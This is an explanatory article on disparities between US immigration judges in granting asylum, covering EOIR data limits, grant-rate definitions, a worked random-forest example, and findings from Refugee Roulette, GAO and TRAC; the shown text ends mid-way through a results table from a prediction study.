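# Judge-to-judge variation in asylum decisions, and what a random forest trained on hearing records can and cannot reveal

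## How asylum cases are decided, what the records contain, and how a random forest reads them

Asylum is a legal status that lets people who fear persecution in their home country stay in another one. In the United States, people whom the government is trying to deport can claim asylum in an immigration court, where one judge decides each case. Judges differ greatly in how often they grant asylum, even within one court. In San Francisco, between fiscal years 2012 and 2017, one judge denied 9.4% of claims and another denied 97.1%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017). TRAC, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, is a nonprofit data project at Syracuse University that publishes asylum outcomes by judge.

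Researchers have measured these differences in hundreds of thousands of court records, and several teams have used the same records to train models that predict who will get asylum. Most are random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees, and they often rely heavily on the judge's identity. What that implies about the judges depends on how cases reach them and how much of each case ends up in the records.

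### The judges and the legal test

Immigration judges are lawyers appointed by the Attorney General. They work in the executive branch, for the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR). Their independence is much less protected than that of federal judges, who hold lifetime posts. The Attorney General can reassign their cases to other immigration judges and overturn any of their rulings, as TRAC's *Immigration Court Primer* explains. TRAC (2026) counted 735 immigration judges at the end of fiscal year 2024 (federal fiscal years run from October to September) and 557 at the end of December 2025.

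To win asylum, a person must show persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The application is generally due within one year of arrival. A person who wins may stay and work, together with a spouse and minor children, and can apply for permanent residence after a year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* (2026) sets out these rules and the weaker protections a judge may grant instead, including withholding of removal and protection under the United Nations Convention Against Torture. Both prevent deportation to the country where the person would be in danger, but neither leads to permanent residence, and the government may still send the person to a third country.

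A judge applying the test has to use judgment in deciding whether to believe the applicant, how likely the harm is and why the persecutor would inflict it. Two judges could read the same file and disagree, so some difference between judges would remain even if all of them applied the law in good faith.

### How a case reaches a judge, and where it goes next

The Department of Homeland Security opens a case by issuing a notice to appear, which charges a person with violating immigration law, and filing it with a court. The person then attends a short preliminary hearing, called the master calendar hearing, to admit or deny the charges and name any protection sought. If the person asks for asylum, the judge schedules a longer hearing on the merits, meaning the facts, evidence and credibility that should decide the claim. A government lawyer argues the other side. The applicant has no right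 to a lawyer at public expense, and many appear without one. Judges generally order the removal of people who miss their hearings, and these "in absentia" orders made up 306,557 of the 485,456 removal orders in fiscal year 2025.

Asylum claims begin in one of two ways. A person who is not in removal proceedings can file an affirmative application with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services. If an asylum officer there turns it down and the person has no other lawful status, the application generally goes to an immigration judge, who considers it afresh. A defensive application starts in court, as a defense against removal. Claims that asylum officers grant never reach a judge, so the only affirmative applications in the court records are those an officer turned down.

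EOIR's *Adjudication Statistics* (2024) lists 17,251 affirmative and 46,870 defensive applications for fiscal year 2015, and 11,918 affirmative and 850,720 defensive applications for fiscal year 2024. Affirmative claims fell from about 27% of filings to just over 1%, so a finding about judges from older records may rest on a rather different mix of applicants from the one judges see now. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 2.4 million asylum applications pending in the immigration courts at the end of fiscal year 2025.

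Each court covers a district, so geography largely determines which court hears a case. The court then assigns a judge. Most researchers have treated this assignment as random, an assumption that a later section examines. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) point out that people typically learn who their judge is before the master calendar hearing. Affirmative applicants have already filed by then, but defensive applicants have not, and some may decide whether to apply based on who the judge is. The judge can also change during a case. In 28.7% of the affirmative cases that Auerbach and Sobel studied, different judges presided over the first and last proceedings.

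Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of EOIR. The Board's published decisions bind every immigration judge, and it issued a record 70 of them in 2025, according to OPB's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy behind the scenes* (2026). Applicants who lose there can take some cases to the federal courts. In principle, appeals should move judges toward a common standard, but the process is slow. In fiscal year 2024, the Board received 50,416 appeals of all kinds and completed 44,785, which left 119,137 waiting.

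### What the records hold and what they leave out

EOIR runs its courts from a large database and releases anonymized copies of it. According to the Deportation Data Project's *EOIR Case Dataset codebook*, one person may have several cases, each case may include several proceedings, and each proceeding may include several hearings. A researcher has to decide which of these counts as one observation, and the choice greatly affects the size of the dataset. The codebook, compiled by people from several universities and legal organizations, warns that there are "many things we do not understand in the data".

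A typical record contains the applicant's nationality and language, the type of case, the charges, whether the person is in custody, and dates from the notice to appear through the decision. It also has codes for the judge, the court (the "base city") and the hearing location, which may be a prison or a detention center. Linked tables list lawyers and applications. The outcome is also recorded as a code. The Department of Justice's list of fields includes a one-letter code for whether the judge ruled orally or in writing, but that code doesn't include the judge's reasoning.

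The records contain almost nothing about the merits of a claim. Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, assembled 234 columns of information on each proceeding, 87 of them about the judge, and still had no data on the grounds of the claim or the justification for the applicant's fear. A researcher can see that a Guatemalan with a lawyer lost before a certain judge in March, but not what she testified, what documents she brought or whether the judge believed her. The records may not even show the legal basis for a denial. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EOIR had no data on whether judges had denied asylum because of the one-year deadline.

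The fields that do exist have gaps and errors. In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (2017), Chen and Eagel found that 80% of the cases in their original file lacked at least one feature. They filled each gap with a constant and added a marker to flag it. Entire records also go missing, which is more worrying. When TRAC received the release for September 2019, 11 files came in a garbled format, and EOIR's replacement omitted 2.8 million records of scheduled hearings. A later version restored those, but TRAC's *Incomplete and Garbled Immigration Court Data Suggest Lack of Commitment to Accuracy* (2019) reports that 896,906 applications for relief, a category that includes asylum, were missing compared with the release of a year earlier. EOIR said it was withholding entire records to protect immigrants' privacy, which puzzled TRAC because the records carried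 no names.

TRAC's *About the Data on Asylum* (2022) reports that 17,706 asylum applications disappeared from EOIR's files between fiscal years 2019 and 2022. In more than 50,000 pending cases, the database also no longer showed the asylum application, for example after the case moved to another court. TRAC could repair those records because the original entry survived elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much this damages comparisons between judges. Losses spread evenly across judges would make the estimates less precise without biasing them, but losses tied to transfers are uneven because some courts transfer more cases than others. The age of a dataset also matters. The two machine-learning studies of 2017 used files from before the 2019 deletions, whereas Raman and colleagues downloaded theirs in January 2022.

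### How the grant rate depends on what counts as a decision

A grant rate is the share of asylum decisions in which the judge grants asylum, so it depends on which outcomes count as decisions. Many applications end without a ruling on the merits because applicants withdraw or abandon them. Judges also close cases on other grounds, or take them off the active docket for a time, which EOIR calls administrative closure. TRAC excludes all of these cases and divides grants by grants plus denials. EOIR did the same for decades, but in late 2018 it switched to dividing by all outcomes.

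The two methods can produce opposite trends from one table. The grants, denials and totals below are EOIR's, and the percentages follow from them.

| Fiscal year | Grants | Denials | All outcomes | Grants as share of merits rulings | Grants as share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,063 | 8,769 | 43,053 | 48% | 19% |
| 2019 | 18,845 | 45,215 | 91,159 | 29% | 21% |
| 2024 | 32,143 | 38,450 | 268,864 | 46% | 12% |

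Between 2015 and 2019, judges became much less likely to grant the claims they ruled on, but grants rose slightly as a share of all outcomes. Over the next five years, the grant rate for claims judges ruled on rose, while grants fell as a share of all outcomes. Grants made up a low share of outcomes in 2024 mainly because EOIR's "not adjudicated" category had grown to 144,920 applications, more than half the total.

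TRAC calls EOIR's newer method misleading because a person whose asylum application closes without a ruling may have won the right to stay on some other ground. That objection is fair if the aim is to describe how applicants fare. But leaving out the unadjudicated cases can distort comparisons between judges, because an applicant who draws a harsh judge may withdraw, and the withdrawal is then left out of that judge's figures. Auerbach and Sobel therefore count every outcome other than a grant as "not granted". Among the affirmative applications they studied, filed between May 2007 and September 2014, judges granted 29.6% and denied 10.3%, and the remaining 60% ended some other way. The grant rate for this group is 74% by TRAC's method and 30% by Auerbach and Sobel's.

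The same problem explains much of the variation among the datasets researchers have used for machine learning. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) used 602,500 records, of which 35% were grants. Chen and Eagel used 492,903 hearings, of which 124,474 (25%) were grants. Raman and colleagues used 5,975,440 proceedings, of which 12.9% ended in a grant.

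The last figure is so low because the dataset covers far more than asylum rulings. It contains 296,485 proceedings for 2005 alone, while EOIR counts 264,536 completed cases of every type in that year. Many of the people in it presumably never applied for asylum, but the calculation counts them as not receiving it. The gap between 35% and 25% is harder to explain. The studies cover different periods and assembled their files differently, and neither reports how it treated withdrawn or abandoned applications. None of the three percentages is the definitive asylum grant rate, and the differences among them affect how impressive a model's results are.

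### A random forest on ten cases

A random forest is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories after learning from examples. Ten invented cases can illustrate how it works, each with three features (judge, country and lawyer) and an outcome.

| Case | Judge | Country | Lawyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | yes | grant |
| 2 | A | X | yes | grant |
| 3 | A | Y | yes | grant |
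| 4 | A | Y | no | deny |
| 5 | B | X | yes | grant |
| 6 | B | X | no | deny |
| 7 | B | X | no | deny |
| 8 | B | Y | yes | deny |
| 9 | B | Y | yes | deny |
| 10 | B | Y | yes | deny |

The program first finds the single question that best separates grants from denials. A common measure of this is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of cases are grants, it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all outcomes in the group are the same and 0.5 when they divide evenly. The ten cases include 4 grants, so their impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Splitting by judge gives one group with 3 grants in 4 cases and another with 1 in 6. The average impurity of these two groups, weighted by size, is 0.32. Splitting by lawyer gives 0.34 and splitting by country gives 0.40, so the program splits by judge, which gives the lowest impurity.

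It then repeats the search inside each group. Among Judge A's cases, the lawyer column separates the 3 grants from the denial. Among Judge B's cases, the best question is which country the person came from. Everyone from Y lost, and of the three people from X, only the one with a lawyer won. The finished set of questions is a decision tree, and answering them in order for a new case leads to a prediction.

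This tree classifies all ten cases correctly, but its rule that Judge B grants asylum to people from X with a lawyer rests on case 5 alone. If the outcome of that case was a fluke, the rule may not hold for new cases.

A forest reduces that risk by growing many trees that differ from one another. The program grows each tree on its own bootstrap sample, which it makes by drawing ten times at random from the ten cases, putting each case back after drawing it. Some cases therefore appear more than once and others not at all. One sample might contain cases 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10. Case 5 is absent, so if a tree splits this sample by judge, Judge B's branch contains only denials.

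The program also considers only a random subset of the features at each split, such as two of the three. Otherwise, nearly every tree would split first on a strong feature such as the judge, and the trees would all make similar mistakes. Suppose a second sample contains cases 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10, and the judge column is unavailable at the first split. The tree divides the cases by country. If the lawyer column is available at the next split, the tree then divides the people from X by lawyer.

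Suppose a new applicant from country X has a lawyer and is assigned to Judge B. The tree from the first sample predicts a denial, and the tree from the second predicts a grant. The forest counts each tree's prediction as a vote. If 620 of 1,000 trees vote for denial and 380 for a grant, the forest predicts denial and gives the case a score of 0.38, the share of trees that voted for a grant.

Real forests work the same way on a larger scale. Chen and Eagel grew 1,000 trees on 137 features, considering about 12 features (roughly the square root of 137) at each split. They stopped dividing a group once it reached 25 cases, which reduced computing time and kept the trees from basing rules on a single person. The output of such a forest is hard to explain briefly because no one can read 1,000 trees at once, so researchers summarize it with feature importance, a score for how much the model relied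 on each input. This score has pitfalls, which are discussed with Chen and Eagel's results.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. In the toy data, a model that uses only the judge's identity, predicting a grant for A and a denial for B, is right in 8 of 10 cases, or 80%. Always guessing "deny" would give the right answer in 6 of 10, and any model has to beat this constant-guess baseline.

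The baseline depends on the grant rate. It is 65% in Dunn and colleagues' dataset, 75% in Chen and Eagel's, and 87% in Raman and colleagues'. An accuracy of 80% would be a substantial gain in the first dataset, a modest gain in the second, and worse than a constant guess in the third. When Dunn and colleagues gave their forest only the judge's identity, it reached 71%, about 6 percentage points better than a constant guess.

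The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a second measure, which shows how well a model ranks cases. The curve plots correctly predicted grants against false ones. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen granted case above a randomly chosen denied one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The toy data contain 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a granted and a denied case. A model that scores each case by its judge's grant rate ranks 15 pairs correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUC is (15 + 4) / 24 = 0.79. The judge-only forest of Dunn and colleagues scored 0.74. The AUC is useful here because always guessing "deny" scores only 0.5, however rare grants are.

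Both measures mean little if a researcher computes them on the cases the model learned from, as the tree with its ten correct answers shows. Researchers therefore usually train the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Dunn and colleagues trained on 482,000 records, the training set, and reported results on the other 120,500, the test set. Chen and Eagel divided their data by time, training on all cases up to the end of one year and predicting those of the next. This is closer to real forecasting, where next year's cases are not yet available to learn from.

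Even a proper test set does not prevent leakage, which is the use of information that contains the outcome or that would not be available when the prediction is made. For example, Raman and colleagues scored each decision by comparing it with decisions in similar cases, then used the scores to predict the same decisions. Their model was 95% accurate, against a baseline of 87%, and they acknowledge the leakage. The scores cannot be calculated until a case has been decided, so the model could not forecast a pending case.

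Leakage can also be less obvious. One of Chen and Eagel's features was the judge's average grant rate, which excluded the current case but included the judge's later decisions. After they removed all features that used later information, the model averaged 79% accuracy over the whole period. Dunn and colleagues tried to prevent leakage from the start by listing every field and marking whether it would be available when the applicant received the first notice.

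### Prediction, cause and legal error

If the judge-only model kept its 80% accuracy on thousands of new cases, that would show that the judge's name predicts outcomes, but not that the judge causes them. Judge B might sit in a detention center where applicants have weaker claims or less time to gather evidence, and Judge A might have decided those cases the same way. The model would predict just as well, because the judge's name would indicate the kind of case that the judge receives.

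Showing that judges themselves cause differences in denial rates requires comparing judges who could have received the same cases. TRAC therefore compares only judges of the same court, which it likens to a drug trial. If the court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge should get roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a large gap in denial rates is unlikely to come from the cases. The judges also need to have served at the same time. Across all courts, the grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half While Wide Disparities Found* (2025), so a judge who retired before the drop may look more generous than a successor only because of when each served.

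Proving that outcomes depend on the judge would not show whether any judge had misapplied the law. If two judges with equivalent caseloads grant 75% and 17% of claims, some applicants would have received a different decision from the other judge. The percentages don't show which judge was right in those cases, and Raman and colleagues note that the data contain no objectively correct decision to check against. Auerbach and Sobel describe two possible standards. A "gold standard" would test judges on model cases with agreed answers, but judges might behave differently in a test, and the model cases might not resemble real ones. Hearing records support only the other, a "community standard", which compares each judge with peers and so cannot detect an error that all of them share.

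Whether a judge's decisions are predictable is a separate question from whether they are lawful. A judge who denies every application filed after the one-year deadline, when no exception applies, is following the law, and the dates make those denials easy to predict. If a judge decided cases by tossing a coin, no model could predict the outcomes better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), and the judge would be violating every applicant's right to a decision on the evidence.

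## Refugee Roulette and the official counts that followed

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) concluded that whether an applicant stays in the United States can depend on a clerk's random choice of judge. It compared decisions at every level of the asylum system, from asylum officers through immigration judges and the Board of Immigration Appeals to the federal courts of appeals. Later counts covered more years and found gaps of a similar size, although they measured them in different ways.

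### The cases in the 2007 study

The immigration court records, which the website asylumlaw.org had obtained through a freedom of information request, covered January 2000 through August 2004. The researchers narrowed the file's 269,756 decisions in four steps before analyzing what influences outcomes.

| Cases removed | Number removed | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned, withdrawn or closed without a ruling | 129,328 | 140,428 |
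| Spouses and children of the main applicant | 26,572 | 113,856 |
| Defensive applications | 46,042 | 67,814 |
| Mexican applicants | 1,371 | 66,443 |

The first step removed almost half the file, including any claims that applicants withdrew because they had drawn a harsh judge. The second step was meant to count each family once, but the records did not label families, so the researchers treated cases with identical entries in every column as one family. One of these "families" had 25 members, so this method may have grouped some unrelated people together.

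Refugee Roulette left out defensive applications mainly to exclude detained people, who have more trouble finding lawyers and evidence. It also left out Mexicans because many had filed for asylum only to get into immigration court, where they could ask for another kind of relief.

To compare judges and courts, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues used a different selection of 78,459 decisions. It covered the 17 courts with at least 1,500 asylum cases and 15 countries whose nationals had at least 500 cases in fiscal year 2004 and a grant rate of at least 30%. The countries included China, Colombia and Haiti but not El Salvador or Guatemala, so the results provide little information about applicants from countries with low grant rates. The researchers kept defensive claims in this selection but excluded judges who worked almost entirely with detained people.

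### Differences within one court

"Refugee Roulette" called a judge an outlier if the judge's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the court's average. In a court with an average of 40%, that means a judge below 20% or above 60%. Among judges with at least 100 decisions, 9 of 31 in New York were outliers, as were 7 of 22 in Los Angeles and 8 of 24 in Miami. Grant rates ranged from 6% to 91% in New York, from 10% to 83% in Los Angeles and from 3% to 75% in Miami. San Francisco had only 3 outliers among 18 judges.

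This test identifies more outliers where the average grant rate is low, as Ramji-Nogales and colleagues acknowledge. A judge 15 percentage points above the average was an outlier in Miami, where the average was 23%, but not in New York, where it was 52%. The same problem affects their results for asylum officers. In Chinese cases, about 60% of officers were outliers in a regional office with an average grant rate of 15%, compared with 7% in an office with an average of 72%. In the second office, even an officer who granted every claim would not have been an outlier.

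The gaps hardly changed when the researchers looked at one nationality at a time, using judges with at least 50 such cases.

| Court and nationality | Court average | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% |

TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* counts only applicants who had lawyers, so the gaps can't be explained by some judges seeing more applicants without lawyers either. Among 22 Miami judges, denial rates for Colombians ranged from 15.7% to 96.5%, and among 17 New York judges, those for Albanians ranged from 5.7% to 96.2%. Judges were much more consistent with some groups. Four Philadelphia judges had denial rates for Indonesians between 82.5% and 98.2%.

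### How much of a gap chance can produce

Even judges who applied the same standard would have somewhat different grant rates, because some would receive stronger cases by chance. Suppose a judge would grant 40% of all the claims that reach the court, and hears 100 of them drawn at random. The number of grants has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from 40) of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. The judge's observed grant rate will lie between 30% and 50% about 97% of the time. With 500 cases, the standard deviation of the rate is only 2.2 percentage points, and the rate will usually lie between 36% and 44%.

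The gap between a court's highest and lowest grant rates is more affected by chance than a single judge's rate is, because it depends on the most extreme result at each end. Adding another judge can widen the gap but never narrow it. If every judge in a court had a true grant rate of 40%, the average gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would be roughly as follows.

| Judges in the court | Gap with 100 cases each | Gap with 500 cases each |
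|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 6 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 20 | 18 points | 8 points |
| 35 | 21 points | 9 points |

A 20-point gap between judges in a large court may mean very little if each has decided only about 100 cases. TRAC therefore leaves out judges with fewer than 100 asylum decisions, and it combined data from fiscal years 2012 to 2017 so that more judges would reach that number.

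Chance cannot explain the largest gaps in those data. Denial rates among San Francisco's 21 judges differed by as much as 87.7 points, and those of Newark's six judges ranged from 10.9% to 98.7%. Newark's judges together granted about 62% of claims, but the harshest granted 1.3% of 149, about 15 standard deviations below the court's overall rate. In Detroit, however, the five judges' rates differed by at most 7.1 points, about what chance alone would produce given their caseloads.

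The outliers in the 2007 study pass the same check. If the judges in New York, Los Angeles and Miami had all shared their own court's true rate and decided 100 cases each, chance would have made fewer than one of the 77 an outlier. The researchers found 24. TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* likewise reports that differences between judges of the same court were generally highly statistically significant, meaning that chance would very rarely produce them if the courts assigned cases at random.

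Still, the gap between extremes exaggerates how far apart most judges are. In San Francisco, two judges granted less than 6% of claims, while the other 19 granted between 47.5% and 90.6%. New York's denial rates ran from 3.0% to 58.5%, but 19 of its 35 judges were between 8.5% and 21.4%. One judge can also greatly change a court's gap. In Los Fresnos, Texas, the gap rose from 3.5 points in TRAC's 2016 figures to 24.0 points a year later. Without one judge who had decided only 112 cases, the later gap would have been 6.9 points.

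TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016) gives a national median gap of 56.8 percentage points between a court's highest and lowest judges, but this is a median over asylum seekers, not over courts. TRAC ranked 48 courts by this gap and found that the median case fell in New York, which had decided about a third of all the cases. Half of asylum seekers therefore went before a court with a gap at least as large as New York's. The median court had a gap of only about 18 points, because many smaller courts, often ones that heard only detained people, showed much less variation.

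### Separating judges from locations

TRAC compares only judges of the same court, where applicants and their access to lawyers are more alike. In its 2017 list, one judge denied 8.6% of 665 claims in New York's main court but 69.7% of 122 claims in its court for detained people. Because the judge was the same, the difference presumably came mostly from the cases and the conditions in which applicants had to prepare them. Someone who compared that judge's detained cases with a colleague's cases in the main court might wrongly attribute the gap to the judge.

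Differences between courts are therefore harder to interpret, even when they are as striking. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, about 400 miles away. Both cities fall under the same federal appeals court, so differences in binding precedent can't explain the gap. The researchers suspected that some courts had developed a tougher culture than others. They knew of no reason for Orlando to attract many more genuine refugees, but they could not rule out that the two cities had drawn people from different parts of China, with different kinds of claims.

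The Government Accountability Office tried to make courts comparable through statistical controls. GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) covered October 1994 through April 2007 and concentrated on 19 courts that handled almost 90% of asylum cases. GAO identified nine factors that affected outcomes:

- whether the application was affirmative or defensive
- the applicant's nationality
- the period in which the judge decided the case
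- whether the applicant had a lawyer
- whether the applicant filed within a year of arriving
- whether the application included dependents
- whether the applicant had ever been in detention (for defensive claims)
- the judge's gender
- the judge's length of experience

After controlling for these, it found that affirmative applicants in San Francisco were 12 times more likely to win than those in Atlanta. That figure is probably a ratio of odds (grants divided by denials) rather than of grant rates, because the uncontrolled grant rates for affirmative claims ranged from 6% in Atlanta to 54% in New York, a ratio of only nine.

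GAO's *Asylum* (2016) extended the data to fiscal years 1995 through 2014 and analyzed 595,795 completed applications from 28 courts and 41 nationalities. Each judge had at least 50 affirmative or 50 defensive cases. GAO calculated grants as a share of all outcomes, whereas its 2008 report used only grants and denials as the denominator, so the two reports' grant rates are not comparable.

The 2016 analysis used a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between judges and between courts at the same time as the effects of the applicants' characteristics. In simplified form, such a model is

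log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + effects of measured characteristics + judge effect + court effect

where *p* is the probability of a grant. The characteristics included nationality, language, a lawyer, dependents, detention and timely filing, along with the judge's gender, experience and caseload and the administration that had appointed the judge. Each judge gets a separate effect, positive for a generous judge and negative for a harsh one. Models of this kind usually assume that these effects follow a bell curve, and they estimate how wide it is.

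GAO then calculated how the chance of asylum for a "representative applicant", a hypothetical person with average characteristics, would vary across the middle 95% of judges or of courts. The results below are for May 2007 through September 2014.

| Type of application | Across judges | Across courts |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 13% to 60% (47 points) | 19% to 48% (29 points) |
| Defensive | 11% to 68% (57 points) | 18% to 56% (38 points) |

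For affirmative applicants, the odds of winning were about ten times as high before a judge at the top of this range as before one at the bottom, and for defensive applicants they were about 17 times as high. These estimates are in one way more reliable than the raw gap between a court's highest and lowest judges, because the model is meant to separate judges' underlying tendencies from chance and the range leaves out the most extreme 5%. Between the period from October 1994 to March 1997 and the latest period, the estimated gap across judges rose from 29 to 47 percentage points for affirmative claims and from 22 to 57 points for defensive ones.

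But the model could not control for the merits of each case, which the records leave out. GAO also noted that some judges might handle special dockets, such as cases of minors, that courts did not assign at random. TRAC's method avoids the first problem if assignment within a court is random, but it can't compare one court with another. Both methods found large gaps between judges, so the weaknesses of either method are unlikely to explain them.

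Some of the variation may come from choices that the law allows. Judges in six of the 12 courts where GAO conducted interviews cited their legal discretion as one reason for different outcomes. For example, two judges may both find an applicant's testimony credible, but one may accept it on its own while the other asks for supporting evidence. These gaps also don't directly measure how many cases two judges would decide differently. A 2026 reanalysis, discussed later, tries to estimate that number.

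### Lawyers, gender and earlier careers

In the 2007 study, having a lawyer was the factor most strongly associated with winning. Among the 66,443 affirmative cases, applicants with a lawyer or other accredited representative won 45.6% of the time, and those without one won 16.3%. Clients of Georgetown University's student law clinic won 89% of their cases in immigration court. Part of the gap may exist because lawyers turn down weak cases. But two of the researchers, who had helped choose the clinic's clients, say the clinic required only a genuine, non-frivolous claim and often picked difficult cases to teach students. After controlling for other factors, GAO later found that having a lawyer was associated with a grant rate 3.1 times as high for affirmative claims and 1.8 times as high for defensive ones. GAO could not measure the strength of the claims lawyers accepted, so these figures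 may also overstate how much a lawyer helps.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also matched the decisions with the biographies of 247 judges. The 78 women granted 53.8% of claims and the 169 men 37.3%. The researchers first suspected that the gap reflected the judges' earlier careers, since 29% of the women but only 9% of the men had worked for nonprofit groups that provided legal help to immigrants or poor people. Careers did seem to matter. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2% of claims, and the rate fell steadily with years of such work, to 31.3% among those with 11 or more. Judges with nonprofit experience granted 55.4%. But the gap between men and women remained among judges with similar careers, and in regressions that controlled for other factors.

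These findings are less certain than the finding that individual judges differ. The study covered tens of thousands of cases but only 247 judges, whose gender and careers may correlate with many other traits. Some judges' employment histories were also incomplete or vague, and when the researchers wrote to 80 of those judges, eight replied.

Later evidence on judges' backgrounds is mixed. In 2008, GAO identified a judge's gender as one of nine factors linked to asylum outcomes. In its data for 2007 to 2014, female judges granted defensive claims at 1.4 times the rate of male judges, but GAO found no meaningful difference in affirmative claims, the only type that Refugee Roulette covered in its 2007 analysis of judges' biographies. GAO left judges' earlier careers out of its 2016 model because it had found in 2008 that they weren't associated with grant rates. The 2008 data included the whole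 period that Refugee Roulette studied, so a change over time can't easily explain why the two studies disagree about careers. The role of a judge's background is therefore much less certain than the fact that judges differ.

Nor did gender predict generosity among asylum officers. Men granted 44% of claims and women 41%.

### Why the researchers rejected quotas

Ordering judges to keep their grant rates within a fixed band, such as 40% to 45%, would be the most direct way to make the rates alike. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues opposed this, partly because nobody knows the right rate, and a court's average could itself be too high or too low. They also saw no principled way to decide how much variation to allow. They thought their own 50% benchmark extremely tolerant, but considered a band of 10% or even 20% around the average too tight, since some judges will receive more strong cases than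 others. The chance calculation supports their objection to the 10% band, which would run from 36% to 44% if the average were 40%. A judge with a true rate of exactly 40% who heard 100 cases would fall outside that band more than a third of the time.

They also objected on practical grounds that a quota might not keep up when conditions in a country changed, and that most countries send too few applicants for a reliable average. The researchers said an unusual grant rate alone was a reason to look more closely at how a judge worked, not to discipline the judge, because the outlier might be the one deciding cases fairly. The issue returned when the government began dismissing judges in 2025.

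"Refugee Roulette" proposed stricter hiring, regular training and government-funded lawyers for applicants who could not afford one. Judges with very high and very low grant rates would meet to discuss why they differed and, if that failed, hear some cases together. The courts also needed more judges and staff. In 2006, 215 judges faced more than 300,000 new cases, or about 1,400 each.

Canada's refugee board reduced differences between its regional offices without quotas. Whenever two offices' grant rates for applicants from the same country differed by more than 30 percentage points, the board investigated. It checked whether its information about the country was current and encouraged its decision makers to discuss their differences. Over time, the number of countries with such a gap fell from more than ten to one or two.

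The researchers did not expect the existing appeals system to fix the problem. The Board of Immigration Appeals ruled for applicants in 37% of asylum appeals in fiscal year 2001, but in only 13% the next year, when Attorney General John Ashcroft was restructuring it so that a single member, rather than three, would decide most appeals. The researchers wanted at least two members to review each asylum case, and they wanted the Board to start keeping and publishing statistics on individual members. They also wanted Congress to move the Board and the immigration courts out of the Justice Department, so that no Attorney General could dismiss Board members or judges over policy disagreements.

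### What happened after the first counts

The Justice Department had begun to respond before *Refugee Roulette* appeared. In August 2006, a month after TRAC published its first study of asylum judges, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered EOIR to review the findings. According to TRAC, EOIR confirmed a problem but attributed it to "a relatively small number of judges", and introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* later found that differences between judges had fallen in 10 of the 15 courts it examined.

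The improvement did not last. TRAC compared fiscal years 2011 to 2016 with 2008 to 2010 and found that the gap between the highest and lowest judges had grown in 12 of 16 courts, and by 27% on average. TRAC suggested that pressure to get through a growing backlog might be partly responsible, but said the evidence did not establish this.

The way TRAC measured the gap may account for some of the increase. The later period was twice as long, so more judges had time to reach the minimum number of decisions, and a gap between extremes tends to grow as more judges are compared. That could explain a small rise such as Philadelphia's, from 26.3 to 28.1 points, but it is much less convincing for Newark, where the gap grew from 32.2 to 82.9 points with only six judges in the later period.

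## Predicting the outcome on the day the case opens

The disparity studies counted how judges had decided past cases. Dunn and colleagues used the same kind of records to forecast new ones. They wanted to tell applicants their chances as soon as the first notice arrived, since an applicant may think the case depends mainly on her own story and not know how much the judge matters. They also argued, tentatively, that if a model can predict a decision before the judge has heard any evidence, the judge may have decided too early.

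### What the model could use

Leakage is common in research on predicting court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. A common fault was training models on the text of final judgments, which includes the verdict. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that models performed worse on cases from the European Court of Human Rights when given only documents written before the judgment.

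Dunn and colleagues avoided this problem by using coded fields instead of text. Their inputs were the applicant's nationality and language, the date of the notice to appear, the court, the hearing location, whether the claim was affirmative or defensive, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge's identity and background.

Some of these facts may not have been settled on the first day. In more than 10% of the cases that Auerbach and Sobel studied, the applicant decided whether to have a lawyer only after the first hearing, and the choice may have depended on the judge. Cases also move between judges, and Dunn and colleagues do not specify whether they used the first judge or the last. No one can know at the start whether an application will reach a ruling. If the data contained only granted and denied claims, the model's forecasts apply only to applicants whose cases will reach one.

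### What each input added

The researchers trained the forests on 80% of the records. They used sevenfold cross-validation to choose the number of trees, from 128 to 1,024. They divided the training records into seven parts, trained on six and checked on the seventh, and repeated this until each part had been used for checking. They then compared forests with different inputs.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Gain over a constant guess | AUC |
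|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "deny") | 65% | – | 0.50 |
| Judge | 71.5% | 6.5 points | 0.74 |
| Judge and date of notice | 73.2% | 8.2 points | 0.77 |
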